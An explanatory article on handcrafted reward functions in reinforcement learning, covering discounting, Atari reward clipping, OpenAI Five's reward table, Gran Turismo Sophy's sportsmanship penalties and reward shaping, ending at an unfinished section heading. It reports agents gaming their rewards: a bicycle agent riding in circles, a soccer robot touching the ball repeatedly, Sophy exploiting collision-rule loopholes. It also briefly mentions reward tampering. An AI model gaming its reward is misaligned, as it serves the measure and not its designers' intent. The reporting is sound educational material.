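# Handcrafted reward functions as a way to give goals to reinforcement learning agents

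## What a reward function is and how it carries a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. For most of the field's history, people wrote this rule by hand, giving, for example, one point for a win at chess or minus one for every step spent in a maze. This is a handcrafted reward function, as opposed to one that a computer learns from data, and it is the main way a designer gives the agent a goal.

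Reward functions are appealing partly because the designer doesn't need to know how to do the task. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, someone has to supply the right answer for each training example, whereas a reward function only has to score what happened. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe this as a major advantage in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, and add that success then depends strongly on how well the reward captures what the designer wants.

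### The loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A complete description of such a problem, called a Markov decision process, lists the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

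One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a penalty of 3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. These two numbers define the whole goal, and one rescue cancels out the reward from three cans. If the designer raised the penalty from 3 to 30, the robot would be more cautious about running down its battery.

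Sutton and Barto assign to the environment anything that the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and so does the computation of reward, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot. They place reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and the agent must not be able to change the task at will.

### A corridor in numbers

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with the exit at cell 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, though stepping left from cell 0 leaves it there. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete attempt at the task). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

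The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Under the policy "always step right" the rewards are 0, 0, 1. The agent does not try to maximise any single one of these but the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counted less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

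At γ = 0.9, the reward of 1 on the third step gives a return of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A policy that goes right, left and then right three times reaches the exit on the fifth step, for a return of about 0.66. So the best policy goes straight to the exit, although the reward function has no term for speed.

The agent prefers the direct policy only because γ is less than 1. With γ = 1, both policies earn exactly 1. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. They ask the student whether the designer has communicated to the robot what it should achieve. A reward of −1 per step would fix this, since the direct policy would then earn −3 and the other −5. The goal given to the agent therefore depends on the discount factor as well as the reward function.

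To choose well, the agent needs some idea of what lies ahead, so it learns a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a situation. That return depends on what the agent will do next, so the correct values differ between policies. For the policy that always steps right, they are 0.81 from cell 0, 0.9 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 2. For a policy that steps left or right at random, they are about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74.

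The agent starts with none of these figures. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the best estimate available in the new state. If all estimates start at 0, each update goes half the way, and the agent walks straight to the exit every time, the effect of the reward spreads back one cell per episode. The first walk changes only the estimate for stepping right from cell 2, which rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the estimate for stepping right from cell 1 rises to 0.225, half of 0.9 × 0.5. On the third, the starting cell gets its first estimate above zero, about 0.10.

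All this assumes that the agent finds the exit. The corridor has a sparse reward, one that comes only at rare events such as success. An agent that moves at random needs 12 steps on average to get out. If the exit were 100 steps away instead of three, the average would be 10,100 steps, and all but the last would give a reward of 0 and nothing to learn from. A dense reward comes at most steps, as when researchers reward a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion. But a dense reward does not always guide the agent, as with the −1 per step in the maze, which is the same whichever way the robot turns.

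### The task, the function and the numbers

People use the word "reward" loosely for three different things. The first is the intended task, which is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down exactly. The second is the reward function, which is a piece of code. The third is the stream of numbers the agent receives while it acts.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use an example to distinguish the designer's intended task, the reward formula, and the stream of rewards the agent receives. An agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the designer wants the goal area to contain unscratched diamonds and no rocks. The formula leaves out the scratches, so it differs from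 the task. The stream also differs from the formula. A reward of 0 may mean that the goal area is empty or that it holds one diamond and one rock, and the agent cannot tell which from the number alone. If a camera supplies the counts and mistakes a painted rock for a diamond, the stream is wrong even though the formula is unchanged.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of reward: evaluation, which measures how well a policy does the intended task, and feedback, which the agent learns from. The usual mathematics uses one function for both and assumes that the reward the agent observes always equals the true one. Designers can separate the two uses, for example by training the corridor agent with extra points for each step to the right but judging the finished agent only by whether and how fast it gets out.

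*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world, but the agent typically gets the program as a black box. It receives the reward for its current situation and learns nothing about the ideas behind it. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. Success gives a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode with 0. Anyone reading the code can see that the robot has to get the coffee, then go to the office, and avoid the decorations. The agent gets only a long run of zeros and, if it is lucky, a 1, so it has to work out these requirements over many attempts.

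The theory doesn't require the reward function to be hidden from the agent. Sutton and Barto say that an agent often knows a lot about how its rewards arise, and that the boundary around the agent marks the limit of its control, not of its knowledge. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the reward function as a small state machine and show it to the agent. For a task that involves fetching coffee, the machine has one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee". The agent can then treat the task as two stages, and can work out from a single step what reward the same move would have earned at the other stage. In their experiments, such agents needed less experience and ended with better policies. Most agents, however, learn only from the reward values they receive.

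In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning until one knows how the rewards as a whole rank different behaviours. The corridor example supports this. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding 1 to every reward means the agent should never leave, because walking straight out now returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52, while pacing forever returns 10.

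### What, not how

Sutton and Barto give the best-known advice on writing rewards, which is that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should get its reward for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it gets a reward for taking pieces, it may find a way to take them even when doing so loses the game.

Designers often know something about how to achieve the goal. The textbook recommends putting such knowledge somewhere other than the reward, such as the agent's initial policy or initial value function. If the designer of the corridor suspects that the exit is on the right, the agent can start with higher value estimates for the cells on that side. Experience can correct a bad initial estimate but not a bad reward, because the agent uses the reward to evaluate that experience.

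The same book later qualifies the advice to reward only the real goal. Because an agent has limited time, limited computing power and a limited view of its surroundings, it may come closer to the designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one. For example, animals cannot observe their own reproductive fitness and mostly cannot measure the nutritional value of food, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes. This works tolerably well, but less well where the food supply differs from the ancestral one. The advice is therefore safe for an agent that can learn from such a reward, and the chess program is a favourable case because it can play as many games as its owners are willing to run.

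### Rewards compared with planning goals

Classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, offers a formal way to give a machine a goal without reward. The designer describes the world as a set of facts that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can be taken, as well as facts it makes true and facts it makes false. A goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and in the simplest version the best plan is the shortest. The planning program works from the goal statement and a full description of what each action does, whereas a reinforcement learning agent usually has neither.

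*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares lists of end facts with reward functions by whether they can make a given course of behaviour optimal, in a setting where each action has one certain result. Suppose a robot should go from the lobby to the office through the kitchen, even though a door connects the lobby and the office directly. No list of end facts makes the detour optimal, because the direct route reaches the same end state in fewer steps. A reward function can make it optimal, and the paper proves that such a function exists for any possible route that never returns to the same state.

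The proof is weaker than the result sounds because it uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the detour. By the paper's own definitions this reward is underspecified, meaning that other behaviour is optimal too. (An overspecified objective singles out the wanted behaviour but uses more terms than it needs.) It is easy to make a stronger case for rewards if the designer can set one for every pair of state and action. A reward of −1 for each move off the kitchen route and 0 for each move along it makes the detour the only optimal behaviour.

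In the other direction, Rani and colleagues give a recipe for turning any planning goal into a reward. The agent gets a fixed positive reward for each goal fact that is true when it takes a special "exit" action, and 0 for everything else. Discounting then favours the shortest plan. This works for a goal with a single fact, but with several facts the rewards add up, and an agent that exits early still collects some of them. Suppose one of two goal facts is already true and the other needs seven more steps. At γ = 0.9, and with 1 point per fact, exiting at once earns 1 and finishing the job earns 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, so the optimal policy exits with the second fact still false. Giving the reward only when all the goal facts are true fixes this.

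So rewards can express more than lists of end facts can, including routes, degrees of success and trade-offs like the one between cans and rescues. Whether they can express every goal, as the reward hypothesis claims, is a separate and contested question. But rewards are harder to read. A reader can quickly check "The suitcase is in the office", while the meaning of a table of rewards depends on the discount factor, how the numbers add up and when the episode ends. Even so, the untrained volunteers in the paper's small user study handled both forms about equally well.

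### From intention to behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes three levels of specifying a system's purpose. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. One example is a robot that should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else.

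With handcrafted rewards, it helps to divide the path from a goal to an agent's actions into intention, code, signal, learning and behaviour. For a robot moving a mug, the intention is that the mug ends up in its new place and nothing gets broken. The code might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. Rudner and Toner suggest this version, which has no term for breaking the mug. The signal is the reward that the code computes from real sensor readings of those distances, including any sensor errors. Learning turns that signal into a policy, using only the situations that came up in training. The behaviour is what the policy does on an ordinary day in somebody's kitchen.

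The designer mainly sees the robot's behaviour. If the robot chips a mug, the cause may be a term missing from the reward function, a faulty distance reading or too little practice with that kind of mug, and the chip looks the same in each case. Sutton and Barto report that the designer usually then adjusts the reward and tries again.

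## How designers turned tasks into numbers

Some tasks come with a score, so the designer has little to write. In chess or backgammon, the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The rules determine who has won, and a few lines of code can check it. This reward leaves out almost nothing if the designer wants an agent that wins, but training a pleasant opponent for beginners would require a different one.

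Mountain car, a standard test problem that goes back to Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, has no score, so designers use elapsed time instead. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to climb the hill on the right. It has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. The reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top. As in the maze example, this makes the fastest policy the best one but doesn't indicate where the goal is. The code only has to check the car's position, which the simulation stores exactly. Fuel use and engine wear don't affect the reward. Some versions of the problem base the reward on the distance to the goal instead, which penalises the car when it backs away to build up speed.

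### Atari scores and clipping

In the 2010s, games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, became a standard test for reinforcement learning. The reward at each frame is the increase in the game's score. In *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, on 49 of these games. They trained a separate network for each game but used the same design and settings for all of them.

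According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible returns in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Bigger rewards cause bigger changes to the network at each update, so settings that suit one game can ruin learning in another. Mnih and colleagues therefore clipped the rewards during training, changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and leaving zeros as they were. They judged the finished agents on the real scores.

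Clipping can change which behaviour is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Suppose the agent has time to eat either one 1,600-point ghost or ten pellets worth 10 points each. The ghost adds more to the score, but after clipping it gives a reward of 1 while the pellets give 10, because the agent is now rewarded for how often it scores, regardless of how many points it earns each time.

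Clipping rewards to between -1 and 1 also distorts losses. Suppose a move gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 100 points otherwise. It loses 9.1 points on average, but its average clipped reward is +0.8, so an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to make the move.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes nothing in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1, and in many other games scoring often and scoring highly go together. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping works well in Atari but does not carry over to other domains. Its alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone, so a ghost worth 160 pellets in Ms. Pac-Man keeps that value. Pop-Art instead rescales the values that the network has to predict, using a running estimate of their average and spread. Whenever the scale changes, it also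 adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, measured in points, stay the same. Overall performance in the paper's tests did not suffer.

A later method compresses the agent's value estimates with a function that grows roughly like a square root. A value of 1,600 becomes about 39 and a value of 10 becomes about 2.3, so large and small rewards remain distinguishable. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant way to train on unclipped Atari scores. Clipping is still used, however. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and +1 and reports their raw scores.

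Researchers also changed the goal without changing the score. Several Atari games give the player a fixed number of lives, and *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the common practice of ending the training episode whenever the agent loses one. If an agent can gain 200 points by sacrificing a life and then expect 900 more from its remaining lives, but can expect only 1,000 in total by playing safe, the sacrifice is the better choice in the real game. Under the training rule, the sacrifice earns only 200 because nothing after the death counts. The rule often helps an agent learn to stay alive, but someone reading only the reward function would miss this change to the goal.

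### The weighted sum

Most tasks have no ready-made score, or have one that arrives too late to be much use for learning. The usual recipe is to list features of the situation that a program can measure, give each a weight and add them up:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a measured quantity, such as metres travelled or energy used, and each w sets how much it counts relative to the others. If a metre of progress adds 1 to the reward and a collision subtracts 50, the agent should accept a collision that gains it more than 50 metres. The designer also decides when an episode ends, for example after a fall, on success or at a time limit.

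*Gym-μRTS* (2021), which trains agents to play a small strategy game, uses a typical handcrafted reward function. The agent gets +10 for winning, −10 for losing, +1 for harvesting a resource, producing a worker or making a valid attack, +0.2 for constructing a building, and +4 for producing a combat unit. The researchers picked these weights by hand with very little tuning. Three combat units earn 12, more than a win, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent can collect more from these intermediate rewards than from winning.

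A reward of 1,000 for winning might fix this, but the researchers deliberately avoided very large rewards for the result. In their experience, which they call anecdotal, large numbers can make the algorithms learn worse. The same problem with scale led to clipping in Atari. A weight therefore depends on what the learning algorithm can handle as well as on how much the designer cares about something.

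### Mataric's foraging robots

This approach predates deep learning. *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) applied it to a group of small wheeled robots that had to find pucks and carry them to a home area. Each robot already had a few built-in behaviours, such as wandering, avoiding obstacles and heading home, and had to learn when to use each one. A reward only for delivering a puck would have come rarely, and noisy sensors and interference from other robots would have made it hard to determine which of a robot's choices had led to it.

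Mataric therefore rewarded several events along the way. A robot was rewarded for grasping a puck and for dropping it at home, and penalized for dropping it anywhere else. Mataric also added two "progress estimators", which gave rewards between these events. While a robot carried a puck, the first estimator rewarded it for moving closer to home and penalized it for moving away. When another robot was nearby, the second rewarded it for increasing the distance between them. The total reward was a weighted sum of the event rewards and the two estimators.

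All of these terms relied on things a robot could detect itself: whether its gripper held something, roughly where it was, and whether another robot was close. The goal was for the group to collect pucks quickly, but no term measured that. A robot that took a puck another robot was about to grab earned as much as one that found a puck no other robot would have reached. Keeping away from other robots was a proxy for not hindering them. That proxy is usually right, but sometimes the group does best if a robot pushes through a crowd to deliver its puck.

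### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five, the program that OpenAI trained to play it, made around 20,000 decisions in that time. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published its entire reward function. These are the main terms:

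| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero |
| Hero dies | −1 | that hero |
| Courier (a unit that carries items) dies | −2 | every hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | that hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | that hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | that hero |
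| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | that hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | that hero |

Killing an enemy has a reward of −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and the designers thought the total was too high without the penalty. The features in a weighted sum often overlap like this, so a single weight can be misleading on its own.

Some terms are more detailed than the table shows. The reward for health is not proportional to health, because the next blow matters more to a hero that is nearly dead. Under the published formula, the reward drops by about 0.56 when health falls from full to half, and by about 1.44 when it falls from half to zero. Berner and colleagues chose this curve and never tuned it.

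The reward function also subtracts the enemies' average reward from each hero's, so that whatever helps one team hurts the other. As the game goes on, it shrinks every reward except the one for the result, multiplying it by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. Heroes become much more powerful late in the game and earn everything faster, so without this correction learning would concentrate on the late stages. The correction also makes gold worth less relative to a win. At the start, 1,000 gold is worth 6 and a win is worth 5. After 45 minutes, the same amount of gold is worth about 0.6, while a win is still worth 5.

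The last adjustment, "team spirit", is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the heroes share their rewards. If one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, that hero keeps everything at a team spirit of 0. At 0.5 it gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1, and at 1 each of the five gets 0.2. The designers wanted the whole team to succeed, which corresponds to a team spirit of 1, but lower values worked better early in training because they gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions.

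The team wrote this reward at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. The code could measure nearly everything that players count, including gold, health, deaths, damage to buildings and the result, but not whether an event was good in context. A hero's death lowered the reward by 1 whether it was a blunder or a sacrifice that won a decisive fight, and the agent had to learn the difference from what happened next.

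The designers used a reward for staying in a lane, one of the three paths between the bases, to tell the agent how to play. At one stage all five heroes were moving along a single lane together, which helped in the short run but gave up the resources elsewhere. The team therefore assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison with and without the assignments found that they had little benefit.

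Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they rewarded the agent only for the game's result. They had to lengthen the agent's horizon, the period over which future rewards count for much, from three minutes to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly, but to the team's surprise it consistently beat a hand-written program, reaching a skill rating of 155 to the program's 100. The full system eventually passed 250, but with far more training, so nobody knows what rating the agent rewarded only for the result could have reached. At least for reaching a decent standard, the detailed rewards reduced the experience the agent needed but weren't essential. The designers based them loosely on a kind of added reward that is proven not to change the best policy, but the proof doesn't cover their version.

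Whatever the reward table's flaws, the team could test the resulting agent by having it play Dota 2. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games.

### Gran Turismo Sophy and sportsmanship

Sony AI trained an agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to win races in a realistic driving game. The agent also had to drive fairly, and the rules of fair driving are vague. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes the agent's reward as a "hand-tuned linear combination", with different weights for each of three tracks.

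The main term in the reward is progress, the number of metres the car has advanced along the centre line of the track since the last observation. The agent gets no progress reward while it is off the track, which discourages cutting corners, and it receives a penalty for the time it spends there. On two of the tracks this penalty grows with the square of the speed, so it is four times as large at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h. There are also penalties for hitting walls and letting the tyres slide.

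These terms taught the agent to drive fast but not to race. Behind a quick opponent, it learned to follow at a safe distance and collect its progress reward without risking a crash. So the designers added a passing bonus proportional to the distance the car gains on each nearby opponent, with an equal penalty for losing that distance. A car that gains ten metres and then loses them earns no net bonus. Otherwise, the agent could have kept earning reward by repeatedly falling back and overtaking, much as an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles for points.

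Collisions were harder to turn into numbers. In a real competition, human judges called stewards decide who was at fault based on context, including how the contact affected the other car, but the game reported only that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to bridge this gap.

The team first penalised the agent for every collision. This made it too cautious, since it was also penalised for collisions that other drivers caused. When the team made the penalty very large to demonstrate the effect, the agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for everyone else to pass and then drove on alone.

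The team then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. It considered training a program to assign blame, but had too few examples of collisions labelled with who was at fault. Instead, it talked to stewards and wrote rules to approximate their judgement. Every version had loopholes, and the agent found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before the team's first public event, in July 2021, the agents were shoving opponents out of the way, and the test drivers warned that stewards would disqualify the agents.

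For the final reward, the designers stopped trying to assign blame exactly. They combined a small penalty for any collision with a larger penalty, proportional to the square of the difference in speed, for running into the car in front. On the fastest track they added a penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as swerving into another car on a straight. The small general penalty closed the loopholes, and the selective ones punished clear offences without making the agent timid. The general penalty didn't make it timid this time either, partly because it drove better by then and had trained against better-behaved opponents. Sophy's team lost to the human drivers in July by 86 points to 70 but won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

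Even then, the code didn't capture all of the intended task. Training produced thousands of policies, which the team filtered with automatic tests before a committee reviewed results and videos to pick the most competitive and best-behaved ones. Test drivers raced against the finalists, and their opinions counted in the final choice. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties in a later experiment, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too unsportsmanlike. So the penalties did convey something about fair driving, but people still had to judge whether the agents drove fairly.

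### From simulators to sensors

Games suited handcrafted rewards because the designer could read almost any physical quantity directly from the program. OpenAI Five's reward used the game's own record of gold and health. Sophy's reward used exact positions and speeds, and the game engine supplied a signal for whether a car was off the track. Off-track driving would have been hard to detect from the map because some tarmac beyond the track's edges counts as in bounds. Simulated experience was also plentiful. Each PlayStation could run up to 20 cars at once, and Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving. If a reward led to bad behaviour, the designers could change it and train again without damaging anything.

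On a physical robot, each feature in the sum is computed from sensor readings. Designers therefore tend to tie robot rewards to events that are easy to detect, such as a bumper making contact or a robot reaching a light. Sensor errors can still corrupt the reward. If one of Mataric's robots had estimated its position wrongly, it could have received a reward for approaching home while driving away from it. A real racing car would have to estimate its progress from cameras or satellite positioning, and driving over a kerb might trigger a sensor that detects collisions by their jolt.

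One way around this is to train the policy in simulation, where the reward function can use exact positions, and then run it on the real robot, since a trained policy doesn't need a reward to act. The difficulty is then that the designer has to build a simulation that resembles the real world closely enough. For example, a penalty for breaking mugs has no effect if simulated mugs never break.

Better measurements would not have solved the problem of assigning blame in Sophy's races, though. The game supplied the position and speed of every nearby car, and the designers still could not write a rule that matched the stewards' decisions. Similarly, a household robot with perfect sensors could locate every object in a room but could not detect whether its owner considers the room tidy.

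Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers report results on established benchmarks with reward functions already written, so much of the field has not had to design its own. A real application has no existing reward function, and the choice of reward becomes a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

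## Adding hints to a reward, and when this changes the task

In the 1990s Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle. At each time step it could twist the handlebars and shift its weight. Its reward was −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step (Randløv, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, 1998). The agent needed about 500 falls to learn the basics (Randløv, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ["How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"], 1998). In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres.

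Randløv partly blames the sparse reward. Suppose the agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and the bicycle falls over. The reward of −1 doesn't indicate which turn was the mistake or what the agent should have done instead. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

The bicycle agent could learn from every fall, but the robot in Robohub's *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* gets a reward only for fitting a ring over a peg. Its initial behaviour is random and can't achieve this from most starting positions, so it doesn't learn.

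Designers therefore often add rewards for apparent progress, a method called reward shaping, to help the agent learn the same task faster. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple tasks. If R is the original reward and F the added one, the agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

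### The bicycle and the soccer robot

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), the agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The two researchers eventually solved this problem, but one of their attempts became the standard warning about shaping. Bahrpeyma recounts that the agent, rewarded for progress, rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. If an agent is rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away, every lap adds to its total reward. Mataric's foraging robots, by contrast, received a penalty for carrying a puck away from home.

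Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same story with a bonus for balancing instead of progress. That bonus could also lead the agent to go in circles, because if turning towards the goal risks a fall, an agent that already earns reward for staying upright may do best to keep circling.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a similar failure in robot soccer. Goals are rare, so the designers added a reward for touching the ball. The robot learned to keep touching the ball instead of trying to score, because the rewards for repeated touches added up to more than the reward for a goal.

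### One loop in numbers

The four-cell corridor, where the exit gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, shows how large a hint has to be to cause this. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.2 every time the agent enters cell 1 ("square B"), to encourage it to move in the right direction.

From B, the exit is two steps away, so walking out returns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent could also step out of B and back in forever, which returns

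0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9³ × 0.2 + 0.9⁵ × 0.2 + … = 0.18 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.947.

The hint has changed the best policy from leaving the corridor to pacing in and out of B. Any hint above 0.19 has this effect. At γ = 0.99, where later rewards keep more of their value, a hint of 0.02 is enough.

One precaution is to keep hints small compared with the real goal. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) did this for a simulated soccer team produced by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies programs and keeps the better ones. A player could improve its score by at most 0.001 points for getting near the ball and 0.01 for kicking it, whereas goals counted in whole points and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined, so a team that could score goals gained almost nothing from extra kicks. But these programs got one score per game, with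 a ceiling on the credit for kicking. A reward given at every step has no such ceiling, so even 0.02 per step can be too much.

Another precaution is to give each hint only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent travels through a network of street panoramas and counts as having arrived when it is within 100 metres of its goal. It starts to receive part of the reward at 200 metres, and at 150 metres the hint is half as large as the reward for arriving. Each panorama gives a hint only once, and only if the agent is getting closer, so the agent can't keep collecting rewards by wandering around the goal. A longer route can still pass more panoramas and collect slightly more reward than a short one, so the researchers reported only the rewards for arriving. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time bonuses in general can't accumulate through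 repetition but can still change which route is best.

### Hints that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of hint that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ (phi), as a rough measure of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the (discounted) potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. If it passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards contribute this to its return:

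[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the next one, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the episode never ends, that term shrinks towards 0, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the new return is the original return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so a policy that was better than another by 0.3 is still better by 0.3. The same argument works from every state, so the best action in each state stays the same too.

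Suppose cell B in the corridor has a potential of 0.2 and every other cell has a potential of 0. Entering B then adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and leaving it subtracts 0.2. Starting from B, each round trip contributes −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.18 = −0.038, so endless pacing returns −0.038 / 0.19 = −0.2. Walking to the exit returns −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, which is 0.9 more than pacing, the same difference as without the hint.

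Without the γ in the formula, entering B would add 0.2 to the reward and leaving it would subtract 0.2. An agent just outside B would then gain 0.2 by entering, but leaving a step later would subtract only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 after discounting, so every visit would give a net gain of 0.02.

The *Reward Shaping* notes credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some other hints are still harmless. A plain bonus of 0.1 for entering B doesn't change the best policy because it is below the threshold of 0.19, but the designer has to know the corridor to be sure of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) later gave the full set of reward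 changes that preserve the optimal policies.

Sometimes the designer wants shaping to change the best policy. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) uses a reward function that favours smooth acceleration and discourages wobbly steering near the goal, and acknowledges that some of its shaping terms are not strictly potential-based. Rewarding smoothness changes the task from arriving to arriving smoothly, which potential-based terms can't do because they don't change which policy is best.

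### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, cells 0, 1 and 2 then have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the exit has a potential of 0. Every step to the right has a total reward of 0. A step to the left from cell 1 has a reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, and the other steps to the left are also negative. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

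In practice, designers use rough substitutes. Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from the number of subgoals the agent has completed, and these substantially reduced learning time. A bad potential can slow learning down but can't make a different policy optimal.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why. It proves that an agent shaped with a fixed potential makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates are higher by that potential. So this kind of shaping amounts to changing the agent's initial value estimates, which is where Sutton and Barto recommend putting a designer's knowledge of how to do a task.

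Designers can also avoid shaping. For the ring and peg, the Robohub researchers found that a penalty on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg produced unwanted behaviour. They preferred to start the robot close to the goal, where even random movements sometimes got the reward, and move the starting positions further away as it learned.

### How episodes end

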